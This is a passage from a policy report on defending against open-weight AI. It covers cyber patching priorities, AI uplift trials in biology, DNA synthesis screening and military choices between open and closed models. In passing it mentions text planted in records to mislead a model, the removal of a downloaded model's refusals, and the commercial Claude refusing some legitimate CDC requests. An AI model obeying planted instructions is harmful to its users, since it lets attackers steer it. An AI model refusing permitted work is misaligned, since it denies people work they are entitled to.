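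Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, proposes giving verified defenders full-strength models, logging every action, and allowing emergency enrolment during major incidents. Ondrejka concedes that an intruder could steal a defender's credentials and a dishonest employee could misuse a local model with its safeguards off. Ondrejka's company sells AI software to military commands and has a commercial interest in the rules. Even so, the proposal to measure how long an authorised defender waits for access to the best available tool would be useful under any policy.

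### Preparing an emergency model

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an attack. The preparation might go like this:

1. Choose a model that fits on hardware the organisation controls, and keep a copy where an intruder on the main network can't delete or alter it.
2. Test it on the records of an old incident that staff already understand. Count the real events it misses and the false ones it reports, and check whether it refuses any of the work.
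3. Cut off its internet access and give it only copies of the records. An attacker may have planted text in them to mislead a model, so it should have no power to change live systems.
4. Limit who can use it, log what they do, and rehearse with the people who would be on duty.

Public benchmark scores can't replace the second step, since a model may do much worse on unfamiliar work, as GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's private tests. An organisation too small to take these steps can instead hire an incident-response firm and ask, before signing, which model the firm would use if a commercial one refused to help.

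### Whether defenders or attackers gain first

Anthropic expects AI to make software much safer in the long run, but warns of a dangerous period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. Defenders have advantages that attackers lack, since a software maker has the source code, can scan it before release and can protect every user with one repair. Firefox is the best example of this so far. Companies also used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This was much faster than the open-source repairs because the companies were fixing their own code.

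Attackers need only one flaw that one organisation hasn't repaired, and unlike defenders, they don't have to test a patch or wait for a maintenance night. They can also use published patches to find flaws, even without access to the best models. Commey (2026) writes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a head start for selected defenders counts only if they deploy protection before attackers get an equivalent model.

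Each view probably fits a different kind of software. A browser that updates itself can benefit within days of a flaw being discovered. A hospital scanner that its manufacturer no longer supports gets more dangerous as models improve, because attackers learn of flaws that nobody will repair. In April 2026, CISA (2026) added a Microsoft Office flaw dating from 2009 to its list of exploited flaws. Attackers are likely to benefit before defenders do in organisations that rely on unsupported equipment.

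### Which measures to take first

Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of the breaches in the latest data from Verizon (2026), the first time in the study's 19 years that this was more common than using stolen credentials. Patching is therefore urgent, but most breaches still began some other way. The measures below are ordered by judgement for an organisation with a few months and a limited budget, because nobody has measured which of them prevents the most damage per dollar.

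| Order | Measure | Why it ranks here | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster patching, starting with internet-facing systems and flaws already in use | The patch exists, and attackers are using the flaw | No help before a patch exists |
| 2 | Basic access controls: a second proof of identity at login, few administrator accounts, divided networks | They work against many attacks and protect machines that still lack patches | Some exploits bypass the login |
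| 3 | Isolating unsupported systems, then replacing them | Their flaws will stay open for good | Replacement can take longer than the window |
| 4 | AI-assisted detection | It can catch intruders who get past everything else | Somebody must be on duty to respond |
| 5 | A vetted self-hosted model | It speeds up the investigation and keeps records private | It helps mainly after a break-in |

The first two priorities are close in rank. A company that already patches within days but protects its administrator accounts with only a password should reverse them. Detection would rank higher for an organisation that state hackers are likely to attack, because those hackers may have exploits for flaws that have no patch.

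The table leaves out funding for open-source maintainers because one hospital or bank can do little about it. For a government or a large software company, it probably belongs at the top of the list. Thousands of organisations may run the same library, and none of them can install a patch that its maintainers haven't had time to write. Anthropic has begun to support maintainers through Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation. The money should pay for people to check reports and write patches, because more scanning would add to the queue of reports.

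### A hospital group with five months

Suppose a hospital group expects an open-weight model to match the newest closed model at writing exploits in five months, or 21 weeks, which is within the four-to-seven-month range AISI measured. The group's technicians have 3,000 patches waiting to be installed, counting each machine separately. They install 100 a week, and another 40 arrive each week, ten of them urgent. The hospital group's figures are invented, but the method works with real ones.

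By the deadline, the technicians will have faced 3,840 jobs and completed 2,100, so 1,740 will remain whichever jobs they do first. If they took the jobs in random order, about 45% of the most dangerous flaws would still be unfixed.

To choose a better order, the group can estimate the chance p that an attacker will use each flaw, the damage L that would result, and the hours h needed to fix it, then start with the jobs that have the highest p × L ÷ h. If two flaws would cause equal damage and take equal work to fix, the group would start with the one an attacker is ten times as likely to use. The estimates will be rough, but they only have to separate the groups in the table. After the ten urgent new jobs each week, the technicians have time for 90 from the backlog.

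| Order | Type of job | Jobs waiting | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internet-facing systems with flaws attackers already use | 150 | 1.7 weeks |
| 2 | Isolating 60 unsupported machines, each taking as long as five patches | 300 | 5 weeks |
| 3 | Other serious flaws in internet-facing systems | 450 | 10 weeks |
| 4 | Login servers, backups and patient records | 600 | 16.7 weeks |
| 5 | Other internal machines | 1,500 | Not finished; time for 390 |

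If the group instead repaired the first 150 flaws at the average pace in Abbasi's data, about 52 would still be open after four weeks. The group should finish work on the unsupported machines early because they will never receive patches. The 1,740 jobs left at the end are all on ordinary internal machines, which an attacker can usually reach only after getting into the network some other way. The network staff, who are not part of the patching team, should therefore spend the first month requiring a second proof of identity at login and separating the patient records and backups from the rest of the network.

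The plan has little room for error. If the open-weight model arrives after four months, the technicians will have finished the first four groups with a few days to spare. If illness or failed updates cut their pace from 100 to 80 jobs a week, they will finish the fourth group slightly after the full five months.

A surge in patches would disrupt the plan more. One recent Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. If the hospital's urgent new jobs also rose fivefold, to 50 a week, the technicians would finish the first three groups in 18 weeks but complete only 150 of the 600 jobs on login servers, backups and patient records. The hospital should watch for a surge from the first month, while it still has time to hire contractors or take some of those systems off the network.

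## Protecting the physical steps towards biological weapons

A downloaded model can write an exploit and run it, but it can't make a biological virus. Someone who wants a biological weapon still has to obtain genetic material, get access to a laboratory and do the work successfully. Because people can remove a downloaded model's refusals, a government has to rely more on protecting these steps, which information can't replace.

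How far defence policy can rely on the difficulty of the physical steps to prevent biological weapons depends on whether models also help people with laboratory work. If they do, lack of skill will stop fewer people, and controls on materials will have to make up the difference.

### Trials with and without a model

The first controlled studies, in early 2024, tested planning on paper. In a study for the research institute RAND, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 36 people planned imaginary attacks, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. The models made no significant difference to how workable the plans were. OpenAI then tested GPT-4 with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students. The model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by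 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because anyone can download models far better than GPT-4.

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the evaluation group METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, a little over a threefold increase. The paper describes novices with access as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

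The largest test of whether this carries over to real laboratory work is a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They worked through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The five tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, and the assessors didn't know who had used a model.

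Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also got further on average, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

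| Study | Participants | Measure | With a model | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Novices | Accuracy on the Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Completed the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Hong and colleagues | The same novices | Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The pooled estimate is fairly good evidence against a very large effect on single tasks. The main result is much weaker evidence, because only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

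The trial could also have overstated or understated what an attacker would achieve. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which physical controls are meant to keep from an attacker. But they had only eight weeks, could not study the tasks at home and could not ask anyone for help.

### Why written tests and laboratory results diverge

Experts write the questions in biology tests, using the right technical terms, whereas a novice often doesn't know what to ask and can't tell when the answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills are also easier to show than to describe, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work to the model. The heaviest users of the models were no more likely than others to succeed at growing cells.

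Poor choices of DNA and method explain some of the trial's failures, which many people took as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found this by reviewing the transcripts and notebooks for the DNA assembly task. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones, often because the model gave bad advice. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 41% of them succeeded at the bench, compared with 21% of the 56.

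The 29 were probably more capable than the rest, so 41% is likely too high for novices in general. Still, the finding matters for policy because better models can fix bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Novices also did better than expected at growing cells, which specialists had thought would depend on learning from a mentor.

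The trial ended in August 2025, its results came out in February 2026, and the reanalysis followed in November. The models tested included o3, which the altered version of gpt-oss roughly matched in biology in August 2025. The trial is therefore a reasonable guide to what novices could do with a downloaded model in 2025, but a poor one for late 2026. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months. Cheaper tests can fill some of the gap. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, which are closer to laboratory work than exam questions are, although no human has to do the work.

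People with some training may be a greater worry than novices because they can recognise a bad answer. Anthropic reported in 2026 that PhD-level biologists writing plans for high-risk biological scenarios scored 0.64 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable, and the biologists did not have to carry them out. GovAI notes that measuring the effect on experts will require new study designs. Skill may stop being much of a barrier before such studies produce results, so it makes sense for governments to tighten control over materials now.

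### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA online. Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare each requested sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If a sequence matches, an employee checks who the customer is and what the work is for, then fills the order, refuses it or reports it. Suppliers have done this voluntarily since they formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, according to GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*. The scientists and AI developers who signed the letter in June 2026 want legislators to make screening compulsory.

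On 5 November 2026 the White House issued rules on buying synthetic DNA and RNA that apply only to recipients of federal money for life sciences research. The security non-profit NTI describes them in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with NIST-verified software and report flagged orders. Recipients may buy benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the laboratory, only if the machines will not run a job without authorisation from a verified screener. Violators can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

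The policy has large gaps. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy synthetic DNA from any supplier. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to them, and California's Assembly Bill 1864 would set similar rules within the state, according to The Scientist's *It’s not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system*. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further objections from biologists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about buyers who order sequences below the minimum length for screening and split their orders among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy's only measure for benchtop machines already in use is to encourage manufacturers to buy them back. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part.

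No EU-wide law requires screening yet. The proposed Biotech Act would, but in June 2026 ministers were still divided over a separate provision to extend drug monopolies, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026). The British government's voluntary guidance, published in October 2024, asks suppliers to screen and buyers to choose suppliers that do.

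RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) estimates what each kind of rule would be worth to the EU, averaged over ten years and after costs:

- **Voluntary guidance:** €193 million a year.
- **A condition of EU research funding, much like the new American policy:** about €1.1 billion a year.
- **A legal duty on all suppliers:** about €4.6 billion a year, or €6 of avoided losses for every €1 spent.

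The ranking is more credible than the amounts, which depend on guesses about how often rare disasters happen and how well screening would prevent them. Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on DNA screening, also helped pay for the research. But the explanation for the ranking is sound. As long as some suppliers don't screen, an attacker can buy from them, and suppliers that do screen bear a cost their rivals avoid.

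Foreign suppliers pose the same problem. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, find that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, have no mandate to screen. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could still spread abroad because foreign suppliers want to sell to American laboratories.

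Even when most suppliers screen orders, someone who is refused by one can try another. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screen, and those that do catch 90% of dangerous orders, a randomly chosen supplier would catch a dangerous order 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). Someone who tried three suppliers would have a 63% chance of getting at least one order through (1 − 0.72³), but a 98% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.28³). Refusing an order therefore achieves little unless the supplier also reports it and somebody acts on the report quickly.

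The calculation assumes that attackers can't tell which suppliers are lax. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and disclosures to keep this uncertain, which limits how much regulators can publish about the suppliers they test.

### Checking the customer

Screening software can't distinguish a vaccine laboratory from an attacker when both order the same sequence, so the supplier has to establish who is ordering it. ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, guidance from the US health department, advises suppliers to verify the legitimacy of everyone who will receive a dangerous sequence, including the end user when someone else places the order. It also advises all parties to record transfers. Under the November policy, certified suppliers must verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years.

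These checks are cheap: RAND modelled the cost at €100 per flagged order, and some companies put the cost of checking a customer at $20. They work best against outsiders with no scientific affiliation, who make up most of the people an open-weight model might newly help. They do much less against trusted insiders. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and someone in such a post would pass any credential check. A state programme can make its own DNA, so it does not need to go through a supplier.

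### The redesigned proteins of 2025

AI worsens a weakness in screening by comparison. A protein can sometimes keep its function after a designer changes much of its sequence, and the DNA that encodes it may then no longer resemble anything in the supplier's database. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, reported in *Science* that they had used openly available design software to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern. The four screening tools they tested did not detect the variants reliably.

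The researchers treated the result as a security flaw. Before publishing, they told the US government and the tools' developers, and helped write a patch. After the patch, the tools caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that computer models rated most likely to still work. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants were dangerous.

The repair worked quickly because only a few companies make screening tools, and all of them wanted it. But it covers only the kinds of designs the researchers tried, so screeners will need similar tests whenever the design software improves. Under the American policy, NIST is to run adversarial tests of screeners and suppliers, and NTI wants Congress to require NIST to include AI-designed sequences in them.

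### Open biological design models

The software in that study was a biological design model rather than a chatbot. Such models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, and they output a new sequence or a prediction about one. Their main users are trained biologists, because somebody still has to make and test the design. Many developers publish their models for other scientists to build on. According to the second *International AI Safety Report*, only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards.

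The best-known attempt to make an open biological model safer involved Evo 2, a genome-trained model that the Arc Institute, a research centre in California, released in 2025. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. As a result, the published model was poor at tasks involving those viruses, as the developers intended.

Excluding the data was less effective against people willing to retrain the model. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the missing material and recovered part of the ability. The recovery was weak, since on one prediction task the retrained model scored 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The missing data is also easier to find than the data filtered out of O'Brien and colleagues' language models, because scientists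 share many genomes in public databases. Restricting the most sensitive data would make the exclusion harder to undo, and Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, treat governing biological data as a separate task from governing models. Such restrictions would do little about data that people have already copied, and they would slow research on the diseases concerned.

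Developers can also watermark what their tools produce. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that watermarks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A supplier that found the watermark could trace the design to the tool that made it. But anyone running an open-weight design model could probably turn the watermarking off, so a supplier could not tell from a missing watermark whether an order was safe.

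### Detecting an outbreak early

If an attacker gets past all these controls, the damage depends on how soon somebody notices. When infections double every three days, a health agency that detects an outbreak 12 days sooner faces one-sixteenth as many cases. Doctors and laboratories report listed diseases, but this is slow for a new disease that looks like flu. Testing sewage can reveal an infection before people see a doctor. The most general method, metagenomic sequencing, reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for.

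In 2024 the American wastewater monitoring network reached less than half of the population, and it can't reach homes with septic tanks. Most of its sites looked for a short list of known pathogens. A signal is useful only if somebody confirms it and acts on it. In February 2020, for example, faulty test kits from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) delayed the country's response to Covid-19 by weeks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the American system is structurally unable to detect and respond to certain classes of threat.

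### Protective equipment and stockpiles

A well-fitted respirator filters out airborne particles whatever pathogen they carry, so it can protect nurses and power-station staff before anyone has identified the disease. That makes it one of the few defences that someone designing a pathogen can't easily get round. Workplaces need to stock respirators in advance, because every country tries to buy them at once in a pandemic.

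Governments have tended to let their reserves run down between emergencies. In March 2020 the US health department said that the national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that a severe pandemic might require. Britain had planned its stockpile for influenza, and it contained no gowns. Disposable masks also expire, and the money to replace them is easy to cut from a budget. Reusable respirators last for years and need less storage space, but hospitals have to clean them and train staff to wear them.

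### Rapid vaccines

Some vaccine technologies let manufacturers keep the same production process and change only the genetic sequence. Britain authorised the first messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine against Covid-19 on 2 December 2020, less than 11 months after scientists published the genome of the virus. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut that to 100 days. At the rate in the earlier example, an outbreak would still double more than 30 times in 100 days, so masks and other measures have to slow the spread in the meantime.

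The speed of COVID-19 vaccine development in 2020 also depended on years of earlier work on related viruses. Decades of effort have produced no vaccine for some pathogens, including HIV. Vaccine development can also lose political support. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

| Measure | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
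|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening and customer checks | Binding on federally funded buyers, in stages until October 2027 | Voluntary guidance of October 2024 | No EU-wide duty; the proposed Biotech Act would create one |
| Disease surveillance | State laws make doctors and laboratories report listed diseases; passing the data to the CDC is mostly voluntary | Doctors and laboratories must report listed diseases | Members must report serious cross-border threats; a 2024 directive adds health monitoring of wastewater, with national laws due by July 2027 |
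| Equipment and stockpiles | Federal law provides for a national stockpile | Mainly government policy | Shared reserves alongside national ones |
| Rapid vaccines | Emergency use authorisation | Temporary authorisation | Conditional marketing authorisation |

### General defences and defences against misuse of AI

Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one of many tools, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness because they help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

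| Measure | Natural outbreak | Laboratory accident | Attack without AI | Attack with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance, respirators, vaccines | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| DNA screening and customer checks | No effect | Sometimes helps | Helps if the attacker buys DNA | Helps if the attacker buys DNA |
| Withholding training data, watermarking designs | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps against users who don't alter the model |

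Screening that prevents only deliberate pandemics can be a better purchase than surveillance that reduces the damage from all pandemics. Suppose that a natural pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in a given year and a deliberate one 0.2%, and that the deliberate one would do D times as much damage. Counting the damage from one natural pandemic as 1, surveillance that cut the damage from either kind by a tenth would reduce expected annual damage by 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.002D). Screening that prevented half of deliberate pandemics would reduce it by 0.5 × 0.002D. If both cost the same, screening is the better purchase when D is greater than 2.5.

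These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But screening probably costs much less than national surveillance, which favours screening even at lower values of D. The same calculation gives a smaller benefit for measures aimed only at AI. If half of all attackers used a design model, and watermarks or missing data stopped a fifth of those, the saving would be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.002D, a fifth of what screening achieves. These measures can still be worthwhile, since they cost the developer little.

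Screening DNA orders offers almost no protection against a state that makes its own DNA. A country facing such an attacker has to rely instead on finding the outbreak early, protecting its essential workers and producing a vaccine quickly.

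## Deciding where armed forces should use open-weight models

Defence ministries want to use AI models as well as guard against them. For each job, they have to decide whether to run an open-weight model themselves or buy a closed one. Dahlgren (2024), in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, made the case for open weights from the Pentagon's point of view. Dahlgren, who works on missile defence at CSIS, wrote the brief in August 2024, while California was considering a bill that could have limited open releases. Dahlgren complained that people were arguing about such limits in national security terms without asking how they would affect military suppliers.

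### Four arguments for open weights

Dahlgren begins with supplier diversity. Training a leading model costs so much that a few companies could control the market. Earlier mergers among American shipbuilders and aerospace firms came alongside slower purchasing and lower capacity. If good models are free to download, a small firm can build a military product without training its own model.

The brief gives more weight to competitive maintenance. A model in a military system needs retraining when conditions change. For example, software that recognises vehicles from the air has to learn what a new enemy vehicle looks like. If only the developer has the weights, no other firm can bid for the retraining, and the ministry has to pay the developer's price or start again with another model. This dependence on one supplier is called vendor lock-in. With an open-weight model, several firms can compete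 for the work.

On security and reliability, Dahlgren argues that a ministry can run an open-weight model on its own machines without first certifying an outside developer. Researchers can also look for weaknesses in a public model and study why it invents facts, a fault that has held back military adoption.

The last argument concerns specialised uses that large AI companies neglect. Dahlgren's best example is document search. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, and documents with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for "cratered runway" can then find a report on airfield damage that contains neither word. In August 2024, open models largely dominated the public ranking of embedding models.

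### The rejected aircraft bid

Dahlgren compares a model's weights to an aircraft's technical data, the drawings and specifications that other firms need to maintain the aircraft. The US Army wanted this data for its Future Long-Range Assault Aircraft, a programme worth nearly $70 billion. According to Dahlgren, the Army rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because the bid did not fully meet the rules for modular design, and chose a manufacturer that gave full access to the data.

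The price difference doesn't show what the data was worth to the Army. According to the headline of the news report Dahlgren cites, the low price couldn't offset an "unacceptable" design metric. An unacceptable bid can lose at any price, so the Army may not have decided that access was worth $3.6 billion.

The comparison is also a better argument for giving the buyer access to a model's weights than for publishing them. The Army got its data through a contract that did not require the manufacturer to publish the drawings. A ministry could demand a closed model's weights in the same way. Dahlgren doubts that developers would hand them over for other firms to modify, but thinks open alternatives would strengthen the Pentagon's position in such negotiations.

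A maintainer also learns less from a model's weights than from drawings. A mechanic can use a drawing to find the part that failed, but a firm that has the weights can retrain the model and still often can't find out why it went wrong, especially if the developer has withheld the training data.

### What Dahlgren left for the Pentagon to measure

| Argument | Evidence in the brief | Still to measure |
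|---|---|---|
| Supplier diversity | The best open model trailed the best closed ones by 1.4 points on a general knowledge test | How many new contractors build on open models |
| Competitive maintenance | The Army's aircraft contract | Whether competition makes retraining cheaper |
| Security and reliability | Warships, satellites and F-16s already use open-source software | Whether open models have fewer weaknesses or errors in military use |
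| Specialised uses | Open models led the ranking for embeddings | Which military jobs open models do better |

The test scores came from the developers, and Dahlgren warned that the test gave an incomplete picture. Some other claims relied on two private meetings that CSIS held in summer 2024, whose participants included AI firms, defence firms and investors. One of these meetings is the only source for the idea that open models could become a secure base for contractors to build on.

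Dahlgren called the evidence preliminary and asked the Pentagon to compare open and closed models on the same tasks and to assess the companies that supply them. Dahlgren also asked it to record where its systems used open models, how many newer contractors relied on them, and how they affected costs. Anyone who cites the brief in 2026 as evidence of savings should ask whether the Pentagon ever made those measurements. A useful cost comparison would cover the full cost of maintaining similar systems with open and closed models, including computers and staff.

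### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon had to work out how to stop using an AI supplier, Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add an "any lawful use" clause to AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too, and it refused. He then designated it a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove its products within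 180 days.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have treated the designations differently. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

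On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a broader 2018 law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so. Unless a court decides otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

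Much of the case concerned whether Anthropic could switch Claude off mid-operation. Lin found that it could not. The military's systems run a fixed copy of the model, which Anthropic can't reach, change or shut down, and the limits on use exist only in the contract. The appeals court majority considered future versions of Claude, each of which Anthropic shapes through training, and wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

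Open-weight models have the same problem. A downloaded model is also a fixed copy, and the ministry gets a better one only if a developer decides to publish it. The ministry can keep the old version indefinitely, use it as far as the licence allows, and hire any contractor to retrain it. Retraining can teach the model about a new vehicle or procedure, but it won't make last year's model as capable as this year's.

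A small incident in 2025 shows why it is useful to be able to retrain a model. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. With an open-weight model, the agency could have reduced the refusals itself if it had staff who knew how.

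The dispute is stronger evidence for Dahlgren's point about lock-in. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, but military users were slow to give up Claude, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*. In April, the press reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. People kept using Anthropic's models because they were good. An open-weight model would have solved that problem only if it had been about as capable.

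Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeal, warned that the company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk a designation. If that discourages companies from bidding, the Pentagon will have fewer suppliers, when Dahlgren wanted it to have more.

### Ways to reduce lock-in without open weights

The Pentagon said its May agreements with eight companies would "prevent AI vendor lock". The agreements cover networks for information classified up to secret and for more tightly restricted data. Federal News Network found it unclear when the models would arrive and what the military would do with them. Nvidia's agreement includes open models, but most of the eight companies sell closed models or cloud services. The Pentagon is therefore diversifying its suppliers mainly by signing more contracts with large companies. Having several suppliers protects it if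 one refuses a job, but these contracts do little for the small firms Dahlgren had in mind.

Cyber Command, which runs the American military's hacking and network defence, is building infrastructure that lets its operators switch between models from any vendor. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, said the system had to work even if they wanted "an open-source made-in-China model", according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*. Such a model would need checks for hidden flaws. Interchangeable infrastructure reduces lock-in for open and closed models alike, but staff still have to test each new model, and instructions or fine-tuning made for the old one may not carry over. Cyber Command is still building the system, so it is too early to know how quickly operators can switch.

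On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). The memorandum bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*) and requires them to get approval before altering a model in military use (Chen, 2026, *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*).

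These rules give the Pentagon some of the control over closed models that it would automatically have over downloaded ones. They matter most when the military uses a model on the company's servers, because the company could cut off access. Lin's findings suggest that the rules add little for a fixed copy on a classified network. The rules also don't give a rival firm the weights it would need to compete for maintenance work, or require a company to sell the Pentagon its next model.

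Contractors have meanwhile tested whether open-weight models are good enough for military work. EdgeRunner AI, an American start-up, fine-tuned the smaller version of gpt-oss on military documents in 2025. It reported that the fine-tuned model matched or beat GPT-5 on most of its tests of military knowledge. This supports Dahlgren's argument about specialised uses, and the model is small enough to run without a data centre. But EdgeRunner wrote the tests and sells the product, and written questions can't show how a model performs in the field. GPT-5 is also more than a year old and well behind the best closed models.

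### The case for closed models

Capability is the main reason to buy a closed model. A six-month lag like that of Amazon's Ergo hardly matters for sorting maintenance records, but it could determine whether an attack on a defended network succeeds.

A defence ministry can download an open-weight model for free, but running it requires computers, engineers and security checks, and most of their cost doesn't depend on how much the model is used. Let F be this fixed cost per year, c the price of one request to a closed model, and m the added cost of one request to the ministry's own model. Running its own model is cheaper only if the ministry makes more than F ÷ (c − m) requests a year.

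Suppose F is $900,000, c is 10 cents and m is 1 cent. The break-even point is then 10 million requests a year, or 2,000 analysts each making 20 requests a day for 250 working days. A smaller office would pay more to run its own model than to use a closed one. These prices are invented, and a closed model on a classified network would also have fixed charges, which would lower the break-even point.

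Support is another cost of using open-weight models. If a closed model fails, the ministry can call the supplier, but the publisher of an open-weight model has no obligation to help. The ministry can pay a contractor for support, as many organisations do for Linux. It would then depend on the contractor, but it could replace the contractor and keep the model.

A good contract can also secure much of the control that open weights offer. The ministry can ask for:

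- a fixed copy on its own machines, with the right to keep using old versions
- permission to fine-tune the model, or to hire another firm to do it
- a copy of the weights held by a third party, which releases them if the supplier closes down or withdraws

These terms are useful only if a supplier will agree to them. Anthropic risked an existing Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million rather than drop two restrictions, and a smaller country has less to offer. Open weights are therefore probably more useful to a ministry with little bargaining power than to the Pentagon.

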